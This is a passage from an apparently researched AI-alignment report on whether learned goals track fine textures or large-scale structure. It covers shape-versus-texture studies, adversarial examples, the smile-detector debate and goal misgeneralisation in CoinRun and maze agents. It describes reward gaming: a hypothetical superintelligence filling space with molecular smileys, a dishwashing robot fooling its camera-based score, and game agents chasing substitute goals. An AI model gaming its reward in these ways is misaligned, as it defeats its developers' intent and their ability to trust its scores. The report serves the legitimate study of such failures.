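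Geirhos and colleagues then looked only at answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People's answers matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and between 17 and 43 per cent for three other networks.

The training pictures seem to explain much of this. Geirhos and colleagues restyled every photograph in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, to look like a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. It also did fairly well on ordinary photographs, with the right label among its top five guesses 82.6 per cent of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4 per cent on the restyled ones by the same measure. The same design could learn larger patterns, but it mostly didn't when texture was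 enough to predict the label.

### Recognition from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that classifying ImageNet images requires little large-scale structure. They built BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 whose top units each receive input from only a small square of the picture. BagNet scores every square for every category and averages the scores, so its output, like that of the imagined network that looks for patches of fur, is a sum over small regions.

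BagNet's top five guesses included the right label 87.6 per cent of the time when it used squares 33 pixels wide, each about 2 per cent of the area of a standard picture. With squares 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5 per cent, which matches AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 93 per cent.

BagNet often recognises the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up. Brendel and Bethge also point out that for a network of this kind, five loose wheels would be stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of one. An agent that valued a high bicycle score from such a network would have a reason to make loose wheels instead of bicycles.

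Ordinary networks resemble BagNet to varying degrees. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures but kept the local textures, the accuracy of VGG-16, an older network, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. They also covered parts of a picture one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, covering parts more than about 30 pixels apart had nearly independent effects, as it would if the network simply added up the evidence from each part. In deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts interacted more.

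Luo and colleagues trained a network to label the parts of street scenes and measured which pixels influenced its top units before and after training. These units had a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels wide, but at first the region with a noticeable influence was only about 100 pixels wide. Training widened that region to almost 150 pixels, though it still covered less than a tenth of the theoretical field's area.

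### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that pitting shape against texture is a poor way to find out what a network depends on. They instead removed most of one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They removed colour by turning pictures grey, reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the squares. A three-by-three grid breaks up the whole object, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up its parts.

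Twenty people and 12 networks classified pictures from 16 categories. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and four of the networks kept after each change to the pictures. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

| | Whole shape disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
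| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters when shuffling broke up the parts. The squares were about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. Since the network remained fairly accurate with the coarse grid but not the fine one, many of the patterns it used were probably wider than 37 pixels but small enough to fit inside 75-pixel squares. Such patterns are much larger than a tuft of fur and smaller than an animal that fills the frame. This estimate is rough because shuffling also creates false edges, and a finer grid creates more of them.

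The better scores further down the table are harder to interpret. They show that newer networks don't need intact parts to classify an image, but a network that used only tiny patches of fur wouldn't need them either. Burgert and colleagues suggest that modern training leads networks to use a wider range of features, so they can still use others when one kind is removed.

The mixture also depends on the subject. Networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied more on texture, perhaps because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour.

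### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

Suppose a network gives a category three points if its texture is present and two points if its shape is. If someone smooths away a cat's fur, "cat" still wins with two points. But if someone gives the cat an elephant's skin, "elephant" wins by three points to two. This network would appear completely biased towards texture in the conflict test, yet lose no accuracy in the removal test. Both results would be right, because the conflict test measures which pattern wins when the two disagree, and the removal test measures whether the network needs texture at all.

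The conflict pictures also have faults. Burgert and colleagues note that the textures in them include colours and bits of shape, and cover the background as well as the object, which gives texture more area. People answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised networks' shape scores about as much as training on restyled pictures did.

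The disagreement is also partly about words, since a pattern that Geirhos and colleagues would count as texture may contain what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. For this report's question, the size of the pattern matters more than its name, and on both accounts older networks relied heavily on patterns smaller than a whole object.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the scoring too. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. When networks could choose from all their labels, they recognised only 4 per cent of the shapes and 21 per cent of the textures in the original conflict pictures.

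Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new pictures from ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. They measured how high each network ranked the right label. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49 on the new ones. Every version they tested of two large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape. OpenCLIP learned from pictures with captions, and DINOv2 from pictures without labels. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that training with language moved classifiers towards shape, though that paper relied on a conflict test.

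Newer models seem to use larger patterns, which gives Lang's objection some support, but they still use small ones too. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. Making one is close to ordinary training, except that the attacker adjusts the pixels instead of the weights and increases the error instead of reducing it. A common limit is a change of at most 8 to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

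A hypothetical example shows why such small changes can matter. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and high contains 3,072 values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. Suppose a network's score adds some of these values and subtracts the rest. Changing every value by 8/255, randomly up or down, typically moves the score by about √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.7. If each change is instead chosen to raise the score, the score rises by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. The second pattern is just as faint as the first but has over fifty times the effect. It also covers the whole picture, so a pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily confined to a small area.

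*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that networks fooled by adversarial examples are often responding to real patterns in the data. Many researchers had regarded these examples as mistakes that better training would remove. For a network that separates dogs from cats, let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature f, scaled to average zero, is *useful* if y × f(x) is positive on average over pictures x. It is *robust* if that average stays positive even when an attacker alters every picture, within a set limit, to make f as misleading as possible. A useful feature that is not robust is called *non-robust*. Ordinary training does not discourage such features, because it rewards only usefulness.

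To find out whether these features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The experiment had five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They altered each training photograph slightly so that this network would put it in a category they had chosen. The network might now call a dog a frog, though people would still see a dog.
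3. They relabelled the photograph with the chosen category.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs, nearly all of which seemed to people to have the wrong label.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

With randomly chosen categories, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original photographs. If the alterations had been meaningless noise that exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing about real frogs from them.

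One possible flaw is that the alterations might slightly strengthen visible features of the chosen category, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version in which the new label followed a fixed rule. For example, every dog was labelled a frog. A network that relied on visible features would learn to label dogs as frogs and would get the test photographs of dogs wrong. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of all the test photographs correctly. On larger photographs from part of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9 per cent in the first version and 64.4 per cent in the second. The invisible detail therefore helps to predict what is in ordinary photographs, and networks learn it even when visible features indicate a different answer.

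### Competing explanations

Ilyas and colleagues don't say that all adversarial examples arise this way. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they accept a demonstration by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. New networks trained on these examples learned nothing useful.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found both kinds in ordinary attacks. They compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. An alteration that affects all of them probably changes a real pattern in the data, while one that affects only the attacked network exploits a flaw in it. The weakest attacks often exploited flaws, and stronger ones mostly changed shared patterns. Alterations that exploited flaws were also easier to undo.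 After small rotations, crops and colour changes, about 86 per cent of the pictures designed not to fool other networks got their correct label back, while about 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label.

Crawford and colleagues also reproduced the relabelling result, but had less success reproducing a companion experiment. Ilyas and colleagues had made a training set meant to contain mainly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. In the replication, a network trained this way classified only 2.0 per cent of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues found that the set still contained non-robust features.

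*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They worked well for networks trained with labels but were hardly usable for networks trained without labels, while robust features worked for both. If so, the invisible detail a network picks up may depend as much on how it was trained as on the pictures.

Another explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. The overlaps cause little trouble on normal inputs, but an attacker can nudge many features at once so that the overlaps add up. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, built small models that represented up to 100 features with 20 units. More superposition generally made the models easier to fool, and training them on adversarial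 examples reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could show only that adversarial training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this explanation to the one from Ilyas and colleagues. According to the paper, training on adversarial examples makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. When the researchers used artificial data in which they had chosen the robust and non-robust features, the networks dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

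Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. They estimated how many independent ways a picture can vary while a network remains at least 90 per cent confident that it shows, say, a cat. Real photographs of one category vary in about 20 ways, but for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The region that the network classifies as "cat" is so large that almost any picture lies close to it. CLIP had the same problem, even when the caption was a string of random letters. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also finds that the number of dimensions matters, but leaves open whether the geometry, the data or the networks are ultimately responsible.

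These explanations are mostly compatible. The relabelling experiment shows that some of the detail is predictive, even if superposition or geometry accounts for the rest.

### What a goal could inherit

This evidence concerns what a classifier's behaviour depends on, but a goal built on a feature would also depend on whatever that feature responds to. A unit that researchers label "dog" may respond to an outline, a patch of fur and a faint pattern across the whole picture, and accuracy on ordinary test photographs doesn't show how much each contributes. Two networks could both classify 95 per cent of the photographs correctly while relying on these cues in very different proportions.

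In Lang's terms, U might give one point for "dog" while f counts several things as evidence of a dog. The difference would matter little around real dogs, since a real dog supplies all of that evidence. It would matter once an agent could produce one kind of evidence more easily than it could produce a real dog.

### Whether training can remove the detail

In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in what networks learn. He meant irregularities that a powerful search could find and exploit, like the ones adversarial examples expose, rather than molecular shapes. He didn't think more computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that correctly classifying every slightly altered picture probably just takes a larger network and more data.

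Zack Davis argued in 2024 that later results favoured Christiano. In *adversarial training*, developers repeatedly search for the most damaging small changes to each training picture and train the network to answer correctly anyway. Davis described a network trained this way to read handwritten digits. To fool it, an attacker had to make changes that people could see, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4 or a 7.

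His main evidence was an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues. They trained image networks adversarially and then searched for somewhat larger changes that would still fool them. These changes were less than a quarter of the typical difference between two ImageNet photographs, but people who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds tended to change their answers too. Random changes of the same size had no effect. Davis took this as a sign that the networks had learned to respond to roughly what people see, and that the squiggles might be removable after all.

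Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, replied that adversarial training seemed to treat symptoms. He argued that networks put too much weight on fine detail and answer confidently when it conflicts with overall shape. Another reader said this was not true of larger models, and the discussion turned to a 22-billion-parameter image model that chose shape 87 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people. Dai asked whether the change came from size or from researchers aiming for a better score on that test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that making a model ten times larger cut the success of attacks by 13.4 per cent on average, and using ten times as much data cut it by 3.2 per cent. But its attacks were mostly things like noise, masks and changes of style, rather than alterations calculated from the network's own weights.

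Later evidence only partly supports Davis. Adversarial training clearly makes networks depend less on faint detail, but Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks accept far too wide a range of pictures. Only a few categories, those with the narrowest range, showed signs of matching human perception. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training didn't make networks more sensitive to shape or texture, so reducing a network's reliance on faint patterns doesn't by itself make it use large ones.

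Dai's other objection is harder to answer. Adversarial training assumes that a slightly altered picture should keep its label, which is reasonable for photographs of dogs. For an AI that judges how good a situation is, nobody has a similar rule for which changes should not affect its judgement, and asking people about every case would be slow and would introduce their own mistakes. The dishwashing robot has a simpler version of this problem. Adversarial training could teach it to ignore faint patterns in its camera image, but a lamp pointed at the lens changes the image a great deal, so training against small changes would not protect against this.

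## The smile detector and the most face-like image

One of the earliest disputes about learned goals concerned a detector for happy people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that developers build love for humans into very capable machines instead of giving them laws to obey, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the trained recogniser into more complex machines, which would get reward when people were happy. In Lang's notation, the recogniser would supply f, and U would assign high value to its "happy" output.

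Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, warned that a machine built to maximise average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, and he suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model. He didn't discuss what else might set off the recogniser.

### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky thought that things requiring far fewer resources than happy people would satisfy the smile detector. In a 2003 email exchange, he suggested quintillions of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness is associated with family, food, freedom and friends, and would act on that model. He wrote that the happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, but that it had never made him think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

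Yudkowsky (2008) made the objection in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he had circulated as a draft in 2006. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If it did, a superintelligence built around that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006) replied by email that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool such a recogniser. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

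Yudkowsky (2006) replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way someone wants. A superintelligence would easily notice that a molecular smiley differs from a human face, but two photographs of the same person also differ. Suppose its training examples included human smiles marked "plus", and dogs, cats, boats and a car marked "minus". Later it encounters galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smileys. The rules "human smiles" and "human smiles and smileys" classify every training example the same way and differ only on the molecular smileys, so the examples can't determine which rule the machine has learned.

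In an earlier email, Yudkowsky had explained why people might never correct the mistake. At first, the machine can't make molecular smileys, so nobody can mark them wrong. By the time it can make them, a few frowning people would count for very little against the vast number of smileys.

Hibbard still expected intelligence to solve the problem. He argued that people overwhelmingly agree a smiley face isn't a human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn this too. By then he preferred a recogniser that kept learning over one that developers froze and hard-wired. Yudkowsky had already objected that such a machine might count tiny speakers playing "Good job!" as agreement.

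Hibbard was probably right that a superintelligence would know what people mean by a smile. But in his original design, the reward came from a recogniser that simpler machines had learned earlier. The superintelligence could know that people would reject a molecular smiley and still get reward for making one, unless something connected that knowledge to its goal.

### What the examples leave open

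Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) supports the argument by counting concepts. In a small invented example, a picture has three pixels, each black or white, so there are eight possible pictures. A concept includes or excludes each picture, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. If the training data include labels for six of the eight pictures, 2² = 4 concepts still fit. For each unlabelled picture, two of these concepts include it and two exclude it.

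There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures 256 pixels wide and high, and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled picture halves the number of concepts that fit the labels, so a million labels would still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000). Exactly half of the remaining concepts include any given picture outside the training set. How the learner classifies a molecular smiley therefore depends on its inductive bias.

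This answers Hibbard's claim that a good recogniser must get the case right, but it doesn't show that the recogniser would fail. If every concept that fits the training data were equally likely, networks would do no better than guessing on new photographs, but they do far better. Later readers of the essay criticised it on these grounds. They also pointed out that Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of building a chess program by training a network on winning and losing games, and that neural networks have since become very good at chess.

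Inductive bias could favour either answer. "A face with an upturned mouth" seems a simpler rule than one that also requires a living person, and the training examples wouldn't penalise it. But a network that has already learned a concept of people because it helps with prediction might attach "happy" to that concept. The inputs also matter, since a picture alone may not distinguish a molecular face from a life-sized one. A recogniser that also received sounds, movement and evidence about size would have a better chance of telling them apart.

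One reader tested a language model on the question, and it rejected the molecular smileys. Another replied that a model trained to get high ratings from people would give that answer regardless of its goals. The test is good evidence that the model represents the human concept, but much weaker evidence about its goals.

Even a perfect smile recogniser might not prevent a bad outcome. *Magical Categories* ends with a machine that recognises exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles, then wires a human face into a permanent smile and copies it. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different flaw, that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and he considered the smiley argument moot after that. Both outcomes occur at the scale of a face or a person, and they are about as bad as the molecular version.

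### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

By 2022, networks could generate photographs of faces that few people would recognise as artificial. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts took this as evidence that networks might learn human values quite well too. She was answering Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. He had argued that if you left out one component, such as the dislike of boredom, the best future by the remaining standards might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

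Grace replied that you could equally call faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks wrong. But a trained network almost never leaves out the nose, although a child drawing from memory does. She showed eight generated faces that she hadn't picked for quality. All of them were normal, though she admitted she had once seen one made of neon green goo. She thought that if AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

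Nate Soares, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that he would be impressed when the image a system rates as most face-like looks like a human face. He accepted that AI can work out what a face is, but he objected that the most face-like thing possible, by the system's own standard, would not look much like one.

Grace's pictures came from a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. You *sample* a face by feeding the generator a new random list. You find a *maximum* by holding the discriminator fixed and repeatedly changing a picture to raise the discriminator's score. Sampling and maximizing can give very different results, even if the score comes from an excellent classifier.

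Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier judges faces only by the width of the eyes divided by the width of the face. In real faces this ratio averages 0.20, in the other training pictures it averages 0.10, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best possible classifier compares how probable a ratio x is in each group. The logarithm of that comparison is

score = (0.20 − 0.10)/0.02² × (x − 0.15) = 250 × (x − 0.15)

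| Eye width ÷ face width | Score | Among real faces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −12.5 | almost never |
| 0.20 | 12.5 | the most common value |
| 0.30 | 37.5 | almost never |
| 1.00 | 212.5 | effectively never |

A generator that had learned the distribution of faces would give most of them a ratio between 0.16 and 0.24. The classifier separates its two groups as well as possible, but a search for its highest score would widen the eyes until they filled the face. Wider eyes are always stronger evidence that an image is not from the other group, and the classifier's training included no faces that were all eyes.

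Readers who sided with Grace argued that people make faces with the generator or a diffusion model, which produce ordinary faces, and that nobody makes them by maximising a discriminator's score. One reader fed a face generator the most probable point in its input space and got an ordinary face. On this view, the success of generators shows how well AI can learn a complicated human concept, and future systems might similarly choose plans by generating ones like the good plans in their training data.

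Those who sided with Soares replied that people avoid maximising the discriminator because they know it would fail. They argued that choosing between options requires a measure of value, and that a planner that picks the highest-scoring option is doing what Soares described. Someone who wants a really good essay needs a way to judge how good essays are, not just a supply of typical ones. One reader added that choosing the most *probable* essay would also go wrong, since it might be a single word or, after correcting for length, one word repeated over and over.

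Ege Erdil objected separately that humans recognise faces almost perfectly, and so can label them reliably, but are much worse at judging whole futures or the plans that lead to them. An AI trained on people's judgements of plans could learn those judgements accurately and inherit their mistakes. This seems a serious problem for Grace's analogy even if the AI only samples.

Soares's test is also demanding. A reader who otherwise doubted his argument expected that a picture made to activate a person's own face-detecting circuits as strongly as possible would look bizarre too. If so, a strange maximum would still show that a system's concept of faces is a poor thing to maximise without limits, but it wouldn't prove that the concept is worse than people's.

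### What maximising does to pictures

Researchers had been running searches like this on image networks for years, under the name *feature visualisation*. They choose a unit or layer and adjust an image's pixels to make that unit or layer as active as possible. DeepDream, which Google engineers published in 2015, became famous for filling photographs with repeated eyes and animal parts. When a score adds up a detector's output over every position in the picture, repeating the detector's pattern raises the score, much as the packing argument predicts. Searches with fewer constraints tend to produce images closer to coloured noise, for the same reason that adversarial examples work.

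*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) showed that the search method accounts for much of the apparent evidence in these results that the networks' concepts are about textures and fine patterns. The paper used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a caption into a list of 512 numbers, and the aim is to find a picture whose list points in the same direction as the caption's. Adjusting the pixels directly can produce an almost perfect match that looks like meaningless noise.

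Fort and Whitaker instead built the picture from many layers of different resolution. The coarsest layer, 1 by 1 pixel, gives the whole picture one colour. The finest has 224 by 224 pixels. They enlarged every layer to full size, added them up and squeezed the total into the allowed range of brightness:

picture = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of the enlarged layers)

The search adjusts all the layers at once. The finest layer could produce any picture by itself, so the coarser ones affect the direction in which the search moves without ruling out any pictures.

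A row of four pixels shows roughly why layered search finds broad patterns much sooner than fine ones. Layered search writes the row as the sum of one number for the whole row, one for each half and one for each pixel. At every step, it changes each number in proportion to how much that would raise the score. If brightening any pixel raises the score equally, the whole-row number rises by 4 units, each half's number by 2 and each pixel's number by 1, so every pixel brightens by 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 units. If the score instead rises when the pixels alternate between lighter and darker, the effects cancel out across the row and within each half, so only the single-pixel numbers change and each pixel moves by 1 unit. A plain pixel search would move each pixel by 1 unit in both cases.

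Two other techniques work against fine patterns. Fort and Whitaker scored 32 copies of the picture at every step, each shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction and with random noise added, so a pattern that worked only in one exact position scored poorly. They also averaged the results from three versions of CLIP, but this helped only slightly. With the shifts, noise and three models but no layers, the pictures had some structure but weren't coherent. Adding the layers produced recognisable volcanoes, city streets and national flags after 100 steps, which takes seconds on one graphics processor. The power of the patterns fell with roughly the square of their frequency, as it does in natural photographs.

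CLIP was never trained to make pictures, so it must have learned a good deal about the large-scale arrangement of scenes. This makes Soares's challenge look less decisive. High-scoring pictures include natural-looking ones as well as noise, and a modest change to the search is enough to find the natural-looking ones.

But Fort and Whitaker had to steer the search in other ways. CLIP responds to written words as well as objects, so they subtracted some of the score for "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the search from spelling out the caption. For many pictures they also subtracted some of the score for "multiple exposure" to discourage overlapping images. Quality varied between runs, and some versions of CLIP made poor generators for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker have no complete theory of why the layers work so well.

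The constraints reflect what people know about photographs. They guide the search to a natural-looking picture with a high score, but that picture may not have the highest score. If a noisy picture scores slightly higher, a system that only maximizes the score would choose the noisy one.

### Searching inside a language model

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to Gemma 3, a Google language model that accepts pictures. They took the model's internal activity for a word such as "Jupiter" at one of its 34 layers, then searched for a picture that produced similar activity at that layer. They repeated this for over 100 concepts at seven layers and asked GPT-5, which was not used in the search, what each picture showed.

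When GPT-5 was given the category, such as "animal", it recognised more than half of the animals and about 70 per cent of the seasons from the first layer. Without that hint, it reliably recognised only animals. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities from any layer. People would not easily recognise many of the pictures that GPT-5 could name, and some of these contained the word itself instead of the thing.

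Gemma's first layer is less shallow than it sounds, because a separate vision network processes the picture before the language layers receive it. The result shows that words and pictures already match at that point, but not that a network can detect whole animals in a single step from pixels. Wybitul and colleagues also weighted the middle of the picture more heavily to encourage a single object there instead of scattered fragments, so some of the large-scale structure came from how they set up the search.

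At layers 15 and 20, the method mostly stopped working. In a separate test, Wybitul and colleagues compared Gemma's activity for "apple" and "orange" with its activity for photographs of the fruit and for random noise. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words matched the noise better than the photographs. A search that only raised this similarity would therefore lead to noise rather than fruit. Another model, InternVL 3, had no such gap, so this may be a quirk of Gemma or of the way they measured similarity. Even so, the same model can seem to have a concept of fruit or of static depending on which layer is used to compute the score.

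So whether a maximum looks odd or natural is weak evidence of whether a network's concept is fine-grained. Whether a search finds large-scale structure or fine-grained patterns depends on the concept, but also on where the search starts, what it can adjust and what other constraints it has to satisfy.

### Which search a planner would resemble

Soares's side can argue that a capable planner would resemble the plain pixel search. People want such a system to find better options than those they already know, so it can't just produce typical ones. Fort and Whitaker could give the search statistics on what photographs normally look like, but nobody has similar statistics for a good future that has never existed. And if developers reward higher scores, training will tend to favour planners that search beyond their initial limits. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* similarly argues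 that systems trained to imitate people pose little risk to humanity's survival, whereas long-term planners are much more dangerous because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than human-like.

Grace's side can reply that no planner could search the world the way an attacker searches pixels. The attacker can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the score, but no one can do this for every atom in a city. A planner has to choose among actions and predict their results using the features it has learned. It would probably settle the broad outline first, as people choose a city to visit before a street. It would mostly consider outcomes it has concepts for, many of them large-scale.

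The planner might also sample candidate plans and pick the one that scores highest. This limits how strange its choice is likely to be. If the sampler produces a certain kind of bizarre plan once in a billion tries, picking the best of 1,000 samples will select that kind at most one time in a million. The limit weakens as the number of samples grows, and it disappears if the planner keeps revising its best plan to raise the score.

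The second answer seems closer to the truth for planners that work mainly through learned concepts. Tiny patterns are still possible, since a planner trained on chemistry also has concepts of molecules. The answer also depends on what the planner can control. The dishwashing robot can change its camera image only by moving plates, water and lamps, which makes a precise pattern of pixels very hard to produce. If it could write to the image file directly, it could run the attacker's search itself.

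## Game-playing agents: coins, cheese and planned routes

Unlike an image classifier, an agent in a video game chooses actions, so researchers can move its apparent target and watch where it goes. The best-known tests of this kind demonstrate *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its developers intended. As with inner misalignment, this can happen even when the reward was good. An agent that gets stuck or runs into monsters has lost its skills, which is a different problem.

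### The moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels collected the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.50 per cent). The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and ran on past it, so it probably got most of its coins because they were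 in its way.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents ignored it much less often, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. So these networks could learn to pursue the coin, but in the original training, going to the end of the level earned the same reward.

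### Whether the end of the level is a larger target

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent probably wasn't pursuing the end of the level. They made the end wall permeable, so that an agent could run through it. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. A goal of reaching the end might have seemed to support Lang's view that learned goals concern large structures, because a level is much bigger than a coin.

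"Move right" is not a large-scale target, because two consecutive frames are enough to tell whether the agent is moving right, however long the level is. The goal also decomposes over moments in Ngo's sense, because the total distance is the sum of the distances covered at each step. The agent seems to have picked up a cue that was easier to learn than the coin.

These agents have an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic responded to something different from the actor. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A researcher who took the critic's output as the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stay at the wall.

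Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or because it comes up more often than the intended one. Another of their games illustrates the second reason. The agent got reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. It acted as if it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than as a means of opening chests.

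The permeable wall ruled out one candidate goal but left others possible. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can identify a goal only under strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments.

### Cheese and corner in one network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. They tested it on about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a square they called the decision square.

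The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A formula based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance helped to predict the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the walking distance. They concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The agent therefore seems to have had at least two targets, with the layout of the maze influencing which one it pursued.

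The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 channels, the high numbers marked the location of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in them with activity from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11 per cent. So the agent's behaviour depended on these channels, mostly because they encoded the cheese's location.

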